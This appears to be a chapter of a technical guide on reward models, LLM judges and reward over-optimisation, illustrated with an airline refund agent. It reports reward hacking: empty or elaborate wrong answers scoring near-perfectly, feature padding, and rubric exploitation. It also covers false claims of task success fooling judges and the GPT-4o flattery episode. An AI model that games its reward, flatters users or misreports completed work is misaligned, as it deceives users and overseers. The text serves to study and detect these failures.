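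Suppose the reward model gives the airline's plain message a score of 1.2 and the vague one 0.2. The formula predicts that an annotator will prefer the plain message 73% of the time. If the annotator does, the loss is −log 0.73, or 0.31. If the annotator picks the vague message, the loss is 1.31. Training then raises the score of the chosen message and lowers the score of the other, and the change is larger when the choice was less expected.

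Adding 100 to both scores would change neither the prediction nor the loss, because the formula depends only on the gap between them. A gap of 1 means a predicted 73% chance that an annotator prefers the higher-scoring reply, a gap of 2 means 88% and a gap of 3 means 95%, but a score of 1.2 means nothing by itself. The added constant can also differ between requests, because annotators only compare replies to the same request. The airline therefore has no basis for sending every message that scores above 1, or for concluding that the agent handles refunds better than baggage because its refund messages score higher. The constant doesn't affect GRPO, which compares only attempts at the same request.

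### When annotators disagree

Suppose 70% of annotators prefer a plain message and 30% prefer a warmer one that is equally correct. The best-fitting gap between the two messages' reward scores is log(0.7/0.3), or 0.85. The gap would be the same if every annotator were undecided and picked the plain message 70% of the time. The scores therefore don't distinguish a minority with a firm preference from annotators who waver at random, and an agent that maximises its score will send everyone the plain message.

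Some disagreements between annotators don't fit any set of scores. Suppose annotators rank three messages, one plain, one warm and one brief, from best to worst. A third rank them plain, warm, brief. Another third rank them warm, brief, plain, and the rest rank them brief, plain, warm. Two thirds of annotators then prefer plain to warm, two thirds prefer warm to brief, and two thirds prefer brief to plain. No set of scores can put plain above warm, warm above brief and brief above plain, so the best fit gives all three the same score and predicts 50% for every pair.

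Annotators may also weigh several qualities at once. If one message is curt but correct and the other warmly promises the wrong refund, annotators who look up the fare rules will choose the first, and many of the others will choose the second. The reward model learns a mixture of correctness and warmth that depends on which annotators the airline hired and how much time they had. The airline could collect separate judgements for each quality, but then it would have to choose the weights itself.

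A reward model's arbitrary preferences among right answers can do harm, even when everyone agrees which answers are right. Malik and colleagues test for this with questions such as "Name a color of the rainbow". Suppose a reward model gives "red" 2.0, "green" 1.0 and the wrong answer "brown" 0.8. It ranks both right answers above the wrong one, but the gap between "red" and "green" is five times the gap between "green" and "brown". Training on these scores would mostly teach a model to say "red". Malik and colleagues therefore also check whether the gap between right and wrong answers is larger than the spread among the right ones.

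### Scoring each step

A process reward model needs a label for each of the agent's twelve steps. People can label them, but this is slow and expensive. The usual automatic method, which Math-Shepherd uses, continues the task from each step several times and counts the successes. If the airline's agent subtracts the fee and then succeeds in six of eight continuations, that step gets a value of 0.75. Labelling all twelve steps this way takes nearly a hundred continuations for a single attempt.

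Eight continuations give only a rough estimate. A measured success rate of 0.75 has a standard error of about 0.15. Many developers reduce the estimate to a yes-or-no label, calling a step correct if any continuation succeeds. If the agent succeeds from a given step 10% of the time, all eight continuations will fail 43% of the time, and the step will be wrongly labelled incorrect.

More continuations would reduce this sampling error, but the method would still measure how likely the agent is to succeed after a step, not whether the step was correct. An agent that misreads the fee may notice and recover, so the misreading gets a good label. A weak agent may fail every time after a correct step, so the correct step gets a bad label.

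In *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning*, Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2025) compared labels from continuations with labels from an LLM judge and from people. They measured how well the resulting reward models found the faulty step on ProcessBench, and how often the models picked a correct answer from eight candidates, averaged over seven mathematics tests.

| Source of labels | Labelled solutions | Finding the faulty step (F₁) | Best of eight (% correct) |
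|---|---|---|---|
| Continuations | 860,000 | 40.1 | 65.9 |
| LLM judge | 860,000 | 46.5 | 65.3 |
| People | 264,000 | 56.5 | 64.9 |

The reward model trained on human labels was the best at finding errors, even with less than a third of the data, but the order reverses in the last column. Zhang and colleagues explain that best-of-eight tests check only the final answer, and the model that wrote the solutions often reached the right answer through faulty steps. A strict scorer marks those solutions down, which lowers its result on the test. In ProcessBench solutions with a right answer and a faulty step, a reward model trained on Math-Shepherd's labels found the error 3.8% of the time, against 38.2% for the one trained on human labels.

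The differences in best-of-eight accuracy are only about a point, and taking the most common of the eight answers did better than any of the three, at 66.2%. The human labels covered different solutions from the other two sets, which may explain part of their lead. The judge and continuation labels covered the same solutions, so comparing those two avoids this problem.

Zhang and colleagues then kept only the solutions for which the judge and the continuations agreed on where the error was. This discarded about 60% of the data, yet a reward model trained on the rest did about as well on ProcessBench as the one trained on all of the judge's labels. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B on a larger dataset filtered the same way, and it scored 73.5 on ProcessBench.

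### Two methods called AgentPRM

An agent's steps are often neither right nor wrong, since an agent that opens the wrong booking page, for example, can go back. Two papers from 2025 propose process reward models for agents, and both use the name AgentPRM.

*Process Reward Models for LLM Agents* (Choudhury, 2025) estimates the value of each step without restarting tasks midway. The agent attempts each task several times from the beginning, and the software groups the attempts that took the same action after the same history. The step's value is the group's average final reward, with later rewards discounted. Many attempts share their early steps, so the averages for those steps are fairly reliable. A late step that only one attempt reached gets that attempt's result.

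Choudhury tested this on ALFWorld, a text game about household chores, using models with 3 billion parameters as both the agent and the reward model. In each of three rounds, he collected 10,000 attempts, trained the reward model on them and then trained the agent against it. Success on unfamiliar tasks rose from 64.9% to 73.9%, 85.8% and finally 88.1%. Using the reward model to pick the best of 16 possible actions at every turn raised it to 91.0%.

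Xi, Liao and colleagues (2025), in *AgentPRM*, train their reward model to predict two things. Promise is the chance that the agent will eventually succeed after taking a step, and progress is how much the step changed that chance. For the airline's agent, these might be:

| Step | Promise | Progress |
|---|---|---|
| Opens the fare rules | 0.50 | +0.10 |
| Subtracts the $60 fee | 0.80 | +0.30 |
| Promises the customer $240 anyway | 0.10 | −0.70 |

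The loss is the sum of the squared errors in both predictions. Xi and colleagues compute the labels with temporal-difference learning, a standard reinforcement-learning technique. The last step's label is the actual result. Each earlier step's label is a weighted average of that result and the reward model's current predictions from that step onwards. One complete attempt is therefore enough to label all of its steps.

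Labelling by continuations used 1.5 to 2.8 times as many tokens as temporal-difference labelling and gave worse results. When the reward model chose the best of 64 attempts at WebShop, a simulated online shop, success was 74.0% with temporal-difference labels and 72.0% with continuations, a difference of two tasks out of 100. The gap was much larger on mathematics, 74.7% against 65.0%. Xi and colleagues also used their reward model to train a 3-billion-parameter agent on two text games, where the agent improved more steadily than with the other reward models they tried.

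### Flattery and the GPT-4o update

People tend to like being agreed with, so a reward model trained on their approval can learn to reward agreement. The best-documented case is an update to GPT-4o that OpenAI released to ChatGPT users on 24 and 25 April 2025 and began withdrawing on 28 April. OpenAI acknowledged in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) that the updated model not only flattered users but also validated their doubts, fuelled anger, urged impulsive actions and reinforced negative emotions.

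OpenAI trains its models on several reward signals at once, covering whether answers are correct, helpful and safe, whether they follow the company's published rules, and whether users like them. The April update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of ChatGPT's replies. OpenAI says this signal is often useful, because a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. But it believes the update's changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery. It adds that user feedback can favour agreeable replies, which probably amplified the shift towards flattery.

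Adding a signal such as user approval can reduce the main signal's influence enough for a flattering reply to outscore an honest one. Suppose the honest reply scores 0.8 on the main signal and 0.4 on user approval, and the flattering one scores 0.6 and 0.9. If the main signal has 90% of the weight and approval has 10%, the honest reply wins by 0.76 to 0.63. If the weights are 60% and 40%, the flattering reply wins by 0.72 to 0.64.

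OpenAI describes its explanation as an early assessment. It doesn't publish the weights or separate the effect of the ratings from that of the other changes, which included fresher data and better use of the model's memory of past chats. The company said in its first post on the episode that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" (quoted in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o / OpenAI News 2025*, 2025). Users generally rate a reply before they see the results of following its advice. Ryan Lowe, a former OpenAI employee quoted in *gpt 4o sycophancy post mortem*, thinks it is risky to use thumbs-up data at all.

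OpenAI missed the problem in its review because none of the tests it required before release checked for flattery. The model did well on the standard tests, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it, but a trial that measures whether users like a model is unlikely to catch a fault that makes them like it more. Some expert testers said that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. OpenAI released it anyway and later called this the wrong decision.

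The airline can look for flattery in its logs by comparing customers who state the refund they expect with customers who don't. If the agent makes more mistakes with the first group, and the mistakes match what those customers asked for, it is agreeing with them instead of reading the fare rules. The airline can also test this directly by sending the same request twice, with the customer expecting $180 the first time and $240 the second, and seeing whether the agent confirms both.

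### Length and formatting

Longer replies often win comparisons because they contain more useful information, and a reward model can learn to reward the length itself. Users in Chang and colleagues' Chatbot Arena data chose the longer reply 65.1% of the time, so a reward model given only which reply was longer would score that reply 0.62 points higher. A reward model can overvalue headings, lists and bold type in the same way.

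In a training log, replies get longer and more heavily formatted as the score rises, while true success stays flat. The airline should check the correlation between length and score within each group of eight attempts. It can also test the reward model before training. *Aligning Agents via Planning* (2026) introduces a benchmark for judging whole agent attempts, designed so that length and format don't indicate which attempt is better. For judges that compare two attempts, it also swaps the order of the attempts, since some judges favour whichever comes first.

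At least some newer reward models seem to lack the length bias. Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Under Attack*, had GPT-4o pad out solutions to mathematics problems without changing the reasoning. The scores from two process reward models fell by an average of only 0.01 and 0.03 on a scale from 0 to 1.

### Style over correctness

Reward models learn from text in which good style and good reasoning usually go together, so they can mistake one for the other. Tiwari and colleagues looked for this in Skywork-o1-Open-PRM and in Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B, the model that Zhang and colleagues had released. They changed either the wording of a solution or its logic, and measured the average change in score:

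| Change | Qwen, 7 billion parameters | Skywork, 7 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Reworded solution | −0.01 | −0.02 |
| Inserted a false assumption | −0.78 | −0.15 |
| Changed the numbers in the question | −0.85 | −0.45 |
| Swapped in an unrelated question | −0.32 | −0.20 |

A reliable scorer would have cut the score heavily in the last three rows. Qwen's good average for false assumptions is misleading because some solutions lost nearly all of their score and others lost almost none. The paper is inconsistent about swapped questions. Its text and graphs indicate that Skywork detects them and Qwen mostly misses them, but the averages in its table suggest the opposite.

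Tiwari and colleagues then trained a small language model, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, with GRPO on AIME 2024 problems, using only a process reward model's score. With the 1.5-billion-parameter version of Skywork as the scorer, the model learned to write elaborate but wrong solutions, and its reward rose from about 0.1 to over 0.8 while its accuracy never exceeded 3–4%.

To find out how much of the gain came from style, they took the trained model's solutions to new problems from AIME 2025 and had them reworded without changing the mathematics:

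| Solutions | Mean reward |
|---|---|
| Before training | 0.246 |
| After training | 0.641 |
| After training, reworded | 0.472 |

Training had raised the score by 0.395, and rewording removed 0.169 of that gain, or 43%. Rewording ordinary solutions lowered the larger Skywork model's scores by only 0.02 on average, so the 0.169 drop probably reflects something the trained model had learned during training. The remaining 57% survived the rewording, but it doesn't show better reasoning, since almost none of the training solutions were correct. The test was also severe, because a small model rarely solves AIME problems and the scorer therefore had hardly any correct solutions to reward.

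The airline can use the same test during training. It takes the highest-scoring messages, has another model reword them without changing the facts, and scores them again. If the scores drop sharply, the agent has been learning phrases that the reward model favours.

### Empty answers and false claims of success

When Tiwari and colleagues used Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B as the scorer, the reward reached a perfect 1.0 within 100 training steps and accuracy fell to 0%. The model being trained answered every problem with only the sentence "Alright, let's solve this problem step by step."

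This reward model scores each step for errors, and a solution's score is that of its worst step. Adding a step can lower the score but never raise it, so the safest solution is a single step that makes no mathematical claim. The model had been one of the best of its size at finding errors on ProcessBench, but all the solutions there were real attempts at the problem. The paper's summary reports rewards above 0.9 with accuracy below 4%, which combines this run with the Skywork run. The 43% figure comes from the Skywork run alone.

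This failure is easy to see in a log, because replies suddenly become short and nearly identical. GRPO cannot easily undo it, because eight identical attempts provide nothing to compare. The airline could prevent it by scoring any attempt that ends without a refund decision as zero.

LLM judges have a related weakness. *OSReward* (2026) tested 27 models as judges of agents that operate computers and phones. The judges readily accepted an agent's claim to have completed a task it had failed, and they made this mistake far more often than they rejected a task the agent had completed. An airline agent could exploit this by writing "Your refund is on its way" without starting the payment. The airline can find such cases by comparing each claim in the closing message with the record of what the agent's tools did.

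### Inputs unlike the training data

A reward model learns from one collection of attempts, so its scores for very different attempts are unreliable. An agent trained to maximise those scores tends to find attempts that score higher than they should.

Tiwari and colleagues measured how wrong a reward model's scores can get by searching for strings of text that raise the scores of faulty solutions. Adding 100 tokens found this way, mostly mathematical connectives such as "Therefore" and "Thus", raised the smaller Skywork model's average score from 0.24 to 0.95. The same string raised the score on new problems from 0.31 to 0.92. The larger Skywork model's score on the new problems rose only from 0.32 to 0.38, and Qwen's scores fell. Each test used only eight solutions. The search also relied on the reward model's internal calculations, which an agent in training can't access.

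Milder versions of the problem arise without an attacker. In Choudhury's experiment, success levelled off in every round, which he attributes to the agent exploiting the reward model outside its training data. Retraining the reward model on the agent's latest attempts allowed further progress. (In a longer run, success eventually fell while the process reward kept rising.)

Searching hard for high scores can have the same effect without training. Xi and colleagues used several reward models to guide a small agent through WebShop, keeping the highest-scoring partial attempts at each step. When they widened the search from two partial attempts with two continuations each to eight partial attempts with eight continuations each, success with a reward model trained only on final outcomes fell from 19.5% to 8.0%. With their own step-by-step reward model, it rose from 30.5% to 62.5%.

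The warning sign in a training log is a rising score on attempts that the starting policy would have been very unlikely to make. A person can use the log ratios from the earlier section on likelihood to find these attempts and read them.

### Scores out of 100

An LLM judge can rank attempts fairly well even when its scores are badly off. In *LLM-to-Flow Distillation*, De Santi, Di Gennaro and colleagues (2026) tested Gemini 3.7 Flash, GPT 5.6 Terra and Claude Opus 5 on peptides, crystals and small molecules whose true properties the researchers could calculate. The judges read a description of each design and estimated one property on a scale from 1 to 100.

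The scores were often far from the true values, and the judges were just as unreliable at estimating the difference between two designs. Yet the scores put designs in the right order more often than chance would. The researchers also had the judges rank whole lists, compare designs in pairs, and sort batches into positive, negative and unsure. All of these methods beat chance. Comparing every pair was no more accurate than the other methods and took far more calls.

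The result is relevant to any training that uses a judge's scores directly, as GRPO does, although it did not come from agents' attempts. The airline could have its judge sort attempts into good, bad and unsure, or replace the scores in each group with ranks. Ranks, however, reward the least bad of eight failures as strongly as the best of eight successes.

A log reveals poor calibration when the judge's average score is only weakly related to the success rate. For example, if an airline's agent succeeds on 40% of refund requests and 80% of baggage requests, but the judge's scores average about 75 out of 100 for both, the airline shouldn't compare scores across the two types of request.

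### What better data and larger models have fixed

Malik and colleagues tested more than 100 reward models and LLM judges on 1,865 requests. For most requests, the scorer had to pick the one good reply out of four, so guessing would score 25%. Four of the results separate the effect of size from that of training:

| Reward model | Overall | Factual accuracy | Mathematics | Precise instructions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
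| Skywork, 8 billion parameters, first version | 73.1 | 69.9 | 62.8 | 42.5 |
| Skywork, 8 billion parameters, second version | 84.1 | 84.6 | 77.6 | 66.3 |
| Malik and colleagues, 8 billion parameters | 72.8 | 74.3 | 61.7 | 44.4 |
| Malik and colleagues, 70 billion parameters | 76.1 | 81.3 | 69.9 | 41.9 |

Both Skywork models are built on Llama-3.1-8B, so the 11-point gain came from how the company trained the second one. Making a model almost nine times larger helped with facts and mathematics, but not with precise instructions such as "Answer without the letter u". The second Skywork model had the highest overall score but still chose wrongly on a third of those instructions.

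The reward model with the highest benchmark score may not be the best one to train with. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) found that, among the top reward models, those with higher scores on the original RewardBench tended to produce worse results when used for training. Scores on *RewardBench 2* track results better when the reward model only picks the best of several replies. For reinforcement learning, Malik and colleagues found that results can be much worse if the reward model and the agent come from different model families.

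Judging agents remains harder than judging single replies. AgentRewardBench contains web agents' attempts at tasks, which experts have labelled for success, unintended side effects and needless repetition. *To Jev or Not to Jev* (2026) tested several LLM judges on 292 of these attempts, 32% of which had succeeded. When a judge passed an attempt, it was right 77–89% of the time, but the judges recognised only 35–65% of the successes. An agent trained on such judgements would often get failing scores for successful attempts.

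These judges were too strict, while those in *OSReward* were too lenient. The two tests used different tasks, and the judges in the first saw text but no screenshots, so neither result shows which way a judge will err on the airline's requests. The airline has to measure both kinds of error on its own transcripts, because a single agreement figure can hide them. In *Recovering Policy-Induced Errors* (2026), a judge called WebJudge agreed with experts 90% of the time but had an F₁ of only 77%, which implies that in every 100 attempts it correctly passed about 17 and got 10 wrong.

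Some of a judge's apparent errors are actually errors in the check it is compared with. In *OSReward*, even the best judges disagreed with existing benchmarks' own checking programs on about a quarter of desktop tasks. *SeekJudge* (2026) had people re-examine every attempt on which a benchmark's rules and an LLM judge disagreed, without telling them which verdict was the judge's. They agreed with the judge more often. The paper also reports that training an agent on the paper's own system, which uses several models to find and read the relevant screenshots, worked at least as well as training on the benchmark's rules.

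Detecting side effects is the clearest remaining weakness. The judges in *To Jev or Not to Jev* were good at spotting needless repetition, with an F₁ of 84–90%, but scored only 27–34% on side effects. Only 19 of the 292 attempts had side effects, so the exact scores for detecting them are uncertain. An airline agent that refunds the right amount but also cancels the customer's return flight could easily pass such a judge. Comparing all the customer's bookings before and after each attempt would catch that mistake without a judge.

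## Measuring over-optimisation during training

Researchers can't detect over-optimisation from the proxy score alone. To find the point at which further training starts to do harm, they need a second, more trustworthy measurement, repeated many times during training. Until 2022, researchers had often noticed over-optimisation but had not measured it carefully, because that would have required people to judge a huge number of outputs.

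### A reward model in place of people

Gao and colleagues avoided the expense of human labellers by using a reward model instead. They took a model with 6 billion parameters from an earlier OpenAI project and treated its scores as the truth. They labelled 100,000 pairs of answers by marking the answer with the higher true score as preferred. They set 10% of the pairs aside for testing and used the rest to train proxy reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then optimised a language model with 1.2 billion parameters against each proxy and tracked the true score of its answers.

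They optimised in two ways. Best-of-n draws n answers and keeps the one with the highest proxy score. The other method was reinforcement learning with PPO, which they ran without a KL penalty in all but one experiment. They measured how far the policy had moved by d, the square root of its KL divergence from the starting policy. For best-of-n, the divergence depends only on n:

KL = log n − (n − 1)/n

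The scores were shifted so that the starting policy's average was zero, and scaled so that one unit was one standard deviation of the true score.

Results for a single question can be erratic, so over-optimisation only becomes clear when scores are averaged over many questions. When the model was asked "What is full of holes but still holds water?", its best answer out of 10 was "A sponge", with a proxy score of 0.23 and a true score of 0.48. The best of 100 was about a tornado, with a proxy score of 0.90 but a true score of −0.34. The best of 30,000 was about a pothole and scored well on both.

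### Two curves and their peaks

On average, the true score rose at first and then fell, while the proxy score kept rising. Gao and colleagues found a formula that fits the true score for each method:

best-of-n: true score = d × (a − b × d)

reinforcement learning: true score = d × (a − b × log d)

The coefficient a reflects how much optimisation helps at first, and b reflects how quickly the proxy's errors reduce the gain. Both come from fitting the curve to data, and their values differ between the two methods and between proxies.

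The researchers chose the formulas by trial and error. They chose the best-of-n formula using results for up to 1,000 answers (about 6 nats), but it then correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000 (about 10 nats). The reinforcement-learning formula probably fails very close to the starting policy, where it implies an infinitely steep rise.

Each curve peaks where its slope is zero. For best-of-n, the slope is a − 2bd, so the peak is at

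d = a/(2b)

and the true score there is a²/(4b). (A caption in the paper calls a/(2b) the maximum score, but it is the distance at which the maximum occurs.) Suppose a = 1 and b = 0.2. The peak is then at d = 2.5, which is 6.25 nats, or the best of about 1,400 answers.

| Answers drawn | KL (nats) | d | True score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 1.40 | 1.18 | 0.90 |
| 100 | 3.62 | 1.90 | 1.18 |
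| 1,400 | 6.24 | 2.50 | 1.25 |
| 60,000 | 10.00 | 3.16 | 1.16 |

Choosing the best of 100 answers gets 94% of the maximum gain. Sampling far more answers than the peak requires loses little of that maximum, because each extra nat takes almost three times as many answers as the one before. With these values, the whole gain would disappear only at 25 nats, which would take about 200 billion answers.

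For reinforcement learning, the slope is a − b − b × log d, so the peak is at

d = exp(a/b − 1)

and the true score there is b × exp(a/b − 1). With a = 1 and b = 0.5, the peak is at d = 2.7, or 7.4 nats, and the true score is 1.36. If b were 0.4, the peak would move to d = 4.5, or 20 nats. An error of 20% in b can therefore put the peak at nearly three times the right divergence. A developer who fits this curve to the early part of a run shouldn't trust it to predict when to stop.

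### What moves the peak

Larger proxies did better in the experiments of Gao and colleagues. With best-of-n sampling, both coefficients, *a* and *b*, changed smoothly with the logarithm of the proxy's parameter count. With reinforcement learning, the same value of *a* fitted proxies of every size, while *b* fell as the proxy grew, so the peak came later and was higher.

More comparisons also helped, but only above about 2,000. Below that, proxies of every size were barely better than chance. A reward model that guesses at random has a loss of 0.693, and training on 2,000 comparisons reduced it only to 0.686. Training on the same 2,000 four times gave 0.684 and didn't improve the true score, whereas 8,000 different comparisons gave 0.655 and a much better true score. An airline with too few comparisons therefore needs new ones, not more passes through the old ones.

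The size of the policy mattered less than the researchers expected. A policy with 6 billion parameters started with a higher true score than one with 1.2 billion and gained less from optimisation. But the true score peaked at almost the same KL divergence for both, and the gap between proxy and true score was almost the same. The researchers tested only these two sizes.

The KL penalty kept the policy from moving as far from its starting point, but at any given distance the true score was the same as without the penalty, so it worked like stopping early. The penalty also raised the proxy score at a given distance, which widened the gap between the two scores. Gao and colleagues warn that these effects may depend heavily on their training settings.

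Reinforcement learning used far more KL than best-of-n, both to reach the peak true score and to pass it. Best-of-n only chooses among the starting policy's answers, while each reinforcement learning step builds on the last. A limit of 6 nats that works for best-of-n would therefore stop reinforcement learning much too soon. The two methods look much more alike when the true score is plotted against the proxy score, although reinforcement learning reached a somewhat higher peak.

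The formula also gives an estimate of what a developer gains by retraining the reward model on fresh comparisons during training. If k rounds cover a total distance d, the final true score rises by

b × d × log k

This assumes that a and b stay the same in every round and that the distances from each round can be summed. Under these assumptions, going from one round to two helps as much as going from four to eight. Gao and colleagues did not test this prediction, but it fits the conclusion of Wang and colleagues' survey that repeated retraining slows over-optimisation with diminishing returns.

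### Why the true score can fall

Some of the gap between the two scores comes from selecting on noise. Suppose a reward model's score is the true score plus a random error. Attempts with very high scores tend to be both better than average and luckier than average. If the true score and the error are independent and normally distributed,

expected true gain = proxy gain × true variance ÷ (true variance + error variance)

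If the true score and the proxy's error have equal variance, a proxy gain of 4 means an expected true gain of 2. If the error has three times as much variance as the true score, the expected true gain is 1. This effect, known as regressional Goodhart, makes the proxy score too optimistic, but it can't make the true score fall, because the expected true gain is always a positive fraction of the proxy gain. Gao and colleagues conclude that the falling true-score curves they observed must have another cause.

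One possible cause is a heavy-tailed error distribution, where very large errors are rare but much more common than under a normal distribution. Suppose the true scores of the airline's attempts have a standard deviation of 1, and the reward model scores every attempt correctly except for one in 1,000, which it overrates by 10 points.

| Attempts drawn, keeping the best | Mean proxy gain | Mean true gain |
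|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.6 | 1.5 |
| 100 | 3.2 | 2.3 |
| 1,000 | 7.7 | 1.4 |

With 100 attempts, the selected one is usually good. With 1,000, the group probably contains an overrated attempt, which wins whatever its quality. (The next section explains why heavy tails also weaken a KL penalty.)

The other cause is behaviour outside the reward model's training data, such as answers much longer than those it was trained on. The reward model's errors on such behaviour get worse as the policy moves away from the starting policy. Gao and colleagues expect that this explains most of the fall in their experiments, and that larger proxies have a smaller b because they score unfamiliar answers more accurately. They did not test that explanation separately.

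They also warn that the curves may not hold for a policy able to manipulate its reward model deliberately, which they thought their own models were too weak to do.

### Over-optimisation without a reward model

Some training methods, such as direct preference optimisation (DPO), need no separate reward model. DPO trains the policy directly on annotators' comparisons. It uses the same loss as reward-model training, but scores each response by the log ratio of its probability under the policy to its probability under the starting policy. Such methods may still over-optimise, even without a separate reward model to exploit.

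Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, found that over-optimisation also occurs in methods that don't train a separate reward model. They trained Pythia models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts, using three such methods (DPO, IPO and SLiC) and seven strengths of KL constraint. GPT-4 judged how often the models' summaries beat those in the dataset. For all three methods, this win rate rose and then fell as the KL divergence grew. With loose constraints, the models often did best after only a quarter of the first pass through the data. The smallest model deteriorated almost at once, while the largest one trained with IPO hardly deteriorated.

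Gao's reinforcement-learning formula fitted these win rates well, but a quadratic in d, the form of the best-of-n formula, fitted about equally well. The results therefore support the claim that win rates rise and then fall, but they don't show which formula is right. The win rates also depend on GPT-4's judgements, which can differ from people's.

Rafailov and colleagues explain the fall by pointing out that very different policies can fit the comparisons equally well. Suppose one of the airline's annotators prefers the plain message and another prefers the vague one. DPO's loss is then lowest whenever the two messages have equal log ratios. They do if the policy writes each message half the time, but also if it almost never writes either and nearly always writes the gushing message, which no annotator has seen.

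For DPO and SLiC, the usual training statistics, such as the loss and the share of comparisons that the log ratio ranked correctly, were only weakly related to the win rate, so they didn't reveal the problem. Developers using these methods need an outside check as much as developers using a reward model do.

### How much optimisation the data can support

Gao and colleagues found that more comparisons help but could not find a clean law for how much. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, published in September 2026, propose one. They model writing an answer as picking from a large pool of possible answers, whose true scores follow a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. The gain over the starting policy then has an upper limit:

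true gain ≤ σ × √(2 × min[K, log(1 + 2pM)])

K is the KL budget in nats, M is the number of comparisons, and p is the share of the pool that is relevant to a given request. The smaller of two limits applies. First, a policy that moves only K nats can't favour the best answers strongly enough to gain more than σ√(2K). Second, M comparisons involve at most 2M different answers, of which about 2pM are relevant, so the policy can do no better than pick the best of those.

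Once K exceeds roughly log(pM), the comparisons contain no more information to guide optimisation. The KL budget should therefore grow with the logarithm of the number of comparisons, and the best achievable gain with the square root of that logarithm. Ten times as many comparisons would justify increasing the budget by about 2.3 nats. If every answer is relevant (p = 1), going from 10,000 to 100,000 comparisons raises the best achievable gain by only about 12%.

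Aouad and colleagues tested the law in an updated version of Gao's experiment. A reward model with 70 billion parameters supplied the true scores, and they trained proxies with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. For each proxy they found the highest true gain that best-of-n could reach with up to 8,192 answers. They then fitted four curves to the peaks. For the smallest proxy, these explained the following shares of the variation:

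| Peak gain grows with | Share explained |
|---|---|
| √(log M) | 99.2% |
| log M | 99.0% |
| √M | 80.3% |
| M | 57.1% |

The first two are too close to tell which fits this proxy better. For the two larger proxies, √(log M) fitted significantly better. The pattern also held with noisy labels, about a third of which differed from the true ranking.

The revision gives developers a reason to set the KL budget according to how much preference data they have. However, the theoretical limit levels off and doesn't fall, so it shows where gains stop but doesn't explain why further optimisation does harm. The experiment also held the number of comparisons per request at 300, so 600 comparisons covered only two requests and 300,000 covered a thousand. Some of the benefit of more data may therefore come from more varied requests. The researchers didn't train any policies, but used best-of-n and the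 reweighting by e^(score/λ) from the first section's table of three messages. Since reinforcement learning uses more KL for the same gain, the airline can't take a budget in nats from these results, though it can expect a larger dataset to support a longer run.

### Over-optimisation in agents

Choudhury recorded the clearest case of over-optimisation in an agent, using a process reward model trained on 10,000 attempts at ALFWorld's household chores. After 400 training steps the agent's success rate began to fall, from 82% to 70%, while its process reward on validation tasks kept rising. This happened even though his method includes a KL penalty.

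He suspected that 10,000 attempts were too few for the reward model to generalise and planned to compare it with one trained on 70,000. But the paper reports both process reward and success rate only for the smaller dataset. For the larger one, it reports only success rates, in a comparison of two loss functions. It is also inconsistent about which dataset its main runs used. More attempts may well delay the fall, but this experiment doesn't establish that.

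Choudhury also tried to detect over-optimisation without measuring the agent's success rate. He trained several reward models on different parts of the data, hoping they would disagree when the agent began to exploit one of them, but their scores all rose together. He leaves open how to do this reliably without the success rate, which takes substantial resources to measure on a large scale.

*Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues, 2026) describes a task where success can be measured with certainty, unlike in most agent tasks. A 4-billion-parameter model had to explain why a set of access rules had allowed or blocked a request by naming which of ten features, such as the tool or the user's role, had settled the decision. Because the rules cover only 124,416 possible situations, a program can work out exactly which features mattered. The true score combines the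 share of named features that mattered with the share of the necessary features that the model named.

In separate runs, the model was trained for 150 steps on the true score and on several flawed versions of it. The true score began at 0.731 in every run.

| Training score | Final training score | Final true score |
|---|---|---|
| Exact | same as true score | 0.871 |
| Are the named features enough to settle the decision? | 0.940 | 0.667 |
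| Are the necessary features among those named? | 0.974 | 0.692 |
| Is the decision itself right? | 1.000 | 0.714 |

The second and third scores don't penalise unnecessary features, so the model learned to name more of them. In one explanation late in training, it named eight when only three mattered. The explanations were of ordinary length, so checking word count would not have revealed this. The last score failed because the model almost always stated the decision correctly, so all attempts in a group scored the same and the model learned nothing from 137 of the 150 steps.

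In all ten repeat runs with other settings, training on the "enough to settle" score ended with a lower result than training on the exact score, and the gap was clear in seven. The size of the gap varied too much to be used for prediction.

### Choosing a check that training never uses

Before training, the airline can test the score on pairs of attempts where it already knows which is better. Arunkumar and colleagues define a scorer's selection error as the share of pairs it ranks the wrong way round, counting ties as half. The score based only on the decision had a selection error of 0.504, no better than a coin toss, and the "enough to settle" score had 0.208. A score with heavy random noise had a higher error than the "enough to settle" score, at 0.308, yet training on it only weakened the learning. The airline should therefore also record whether the mistakes mostly overrate attempts,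 since an agent can exploit those mistakes. The pairs should include attempts with padding, false promises and unfounded claims of success, even if the starting policy rarely produces them.

This test can't cover everything the agent will learn to do, so the airline also needs a check during training that never affects the agent's updates. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) used such a check in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*. They trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model to answer medical and science questions. For each question, an LLM judge marked which of the criteria in a rubric the answer met. A panel of three stronger models from different companies applied the same rubrics, but only for evaluation.

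With GPT-4o-mini as the training judge, the score it gave kept rising while the panel's score levelled off. Every 25 steps, the researchers measured what share of the criteria the training judge had newly marked as met were rejected by all three panel members. On medical questions, this share rose from 39% to 65%. On HealthBench, a separate medical test, the model peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450. With a stronger training judge, GPT-OSS-120B, the share rejected on medical questions was only 15–21%, and the HealthBench result was still improving at the end of training.

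Mahmoud and colleagues also found a warning sign that needs no second judge. They had the policy write answers with the rubric in its prompt, then compared how likely the same policy was to write those answers with and without the rubric. The two probabilities moved closer together as the policy learned the rubric's criteria. In all four main runs, this measure peaked within 100 steps of the peak in the panel's score. It can show that learning from the rubric has stalled, but it doesn't measure the rubric's quality.

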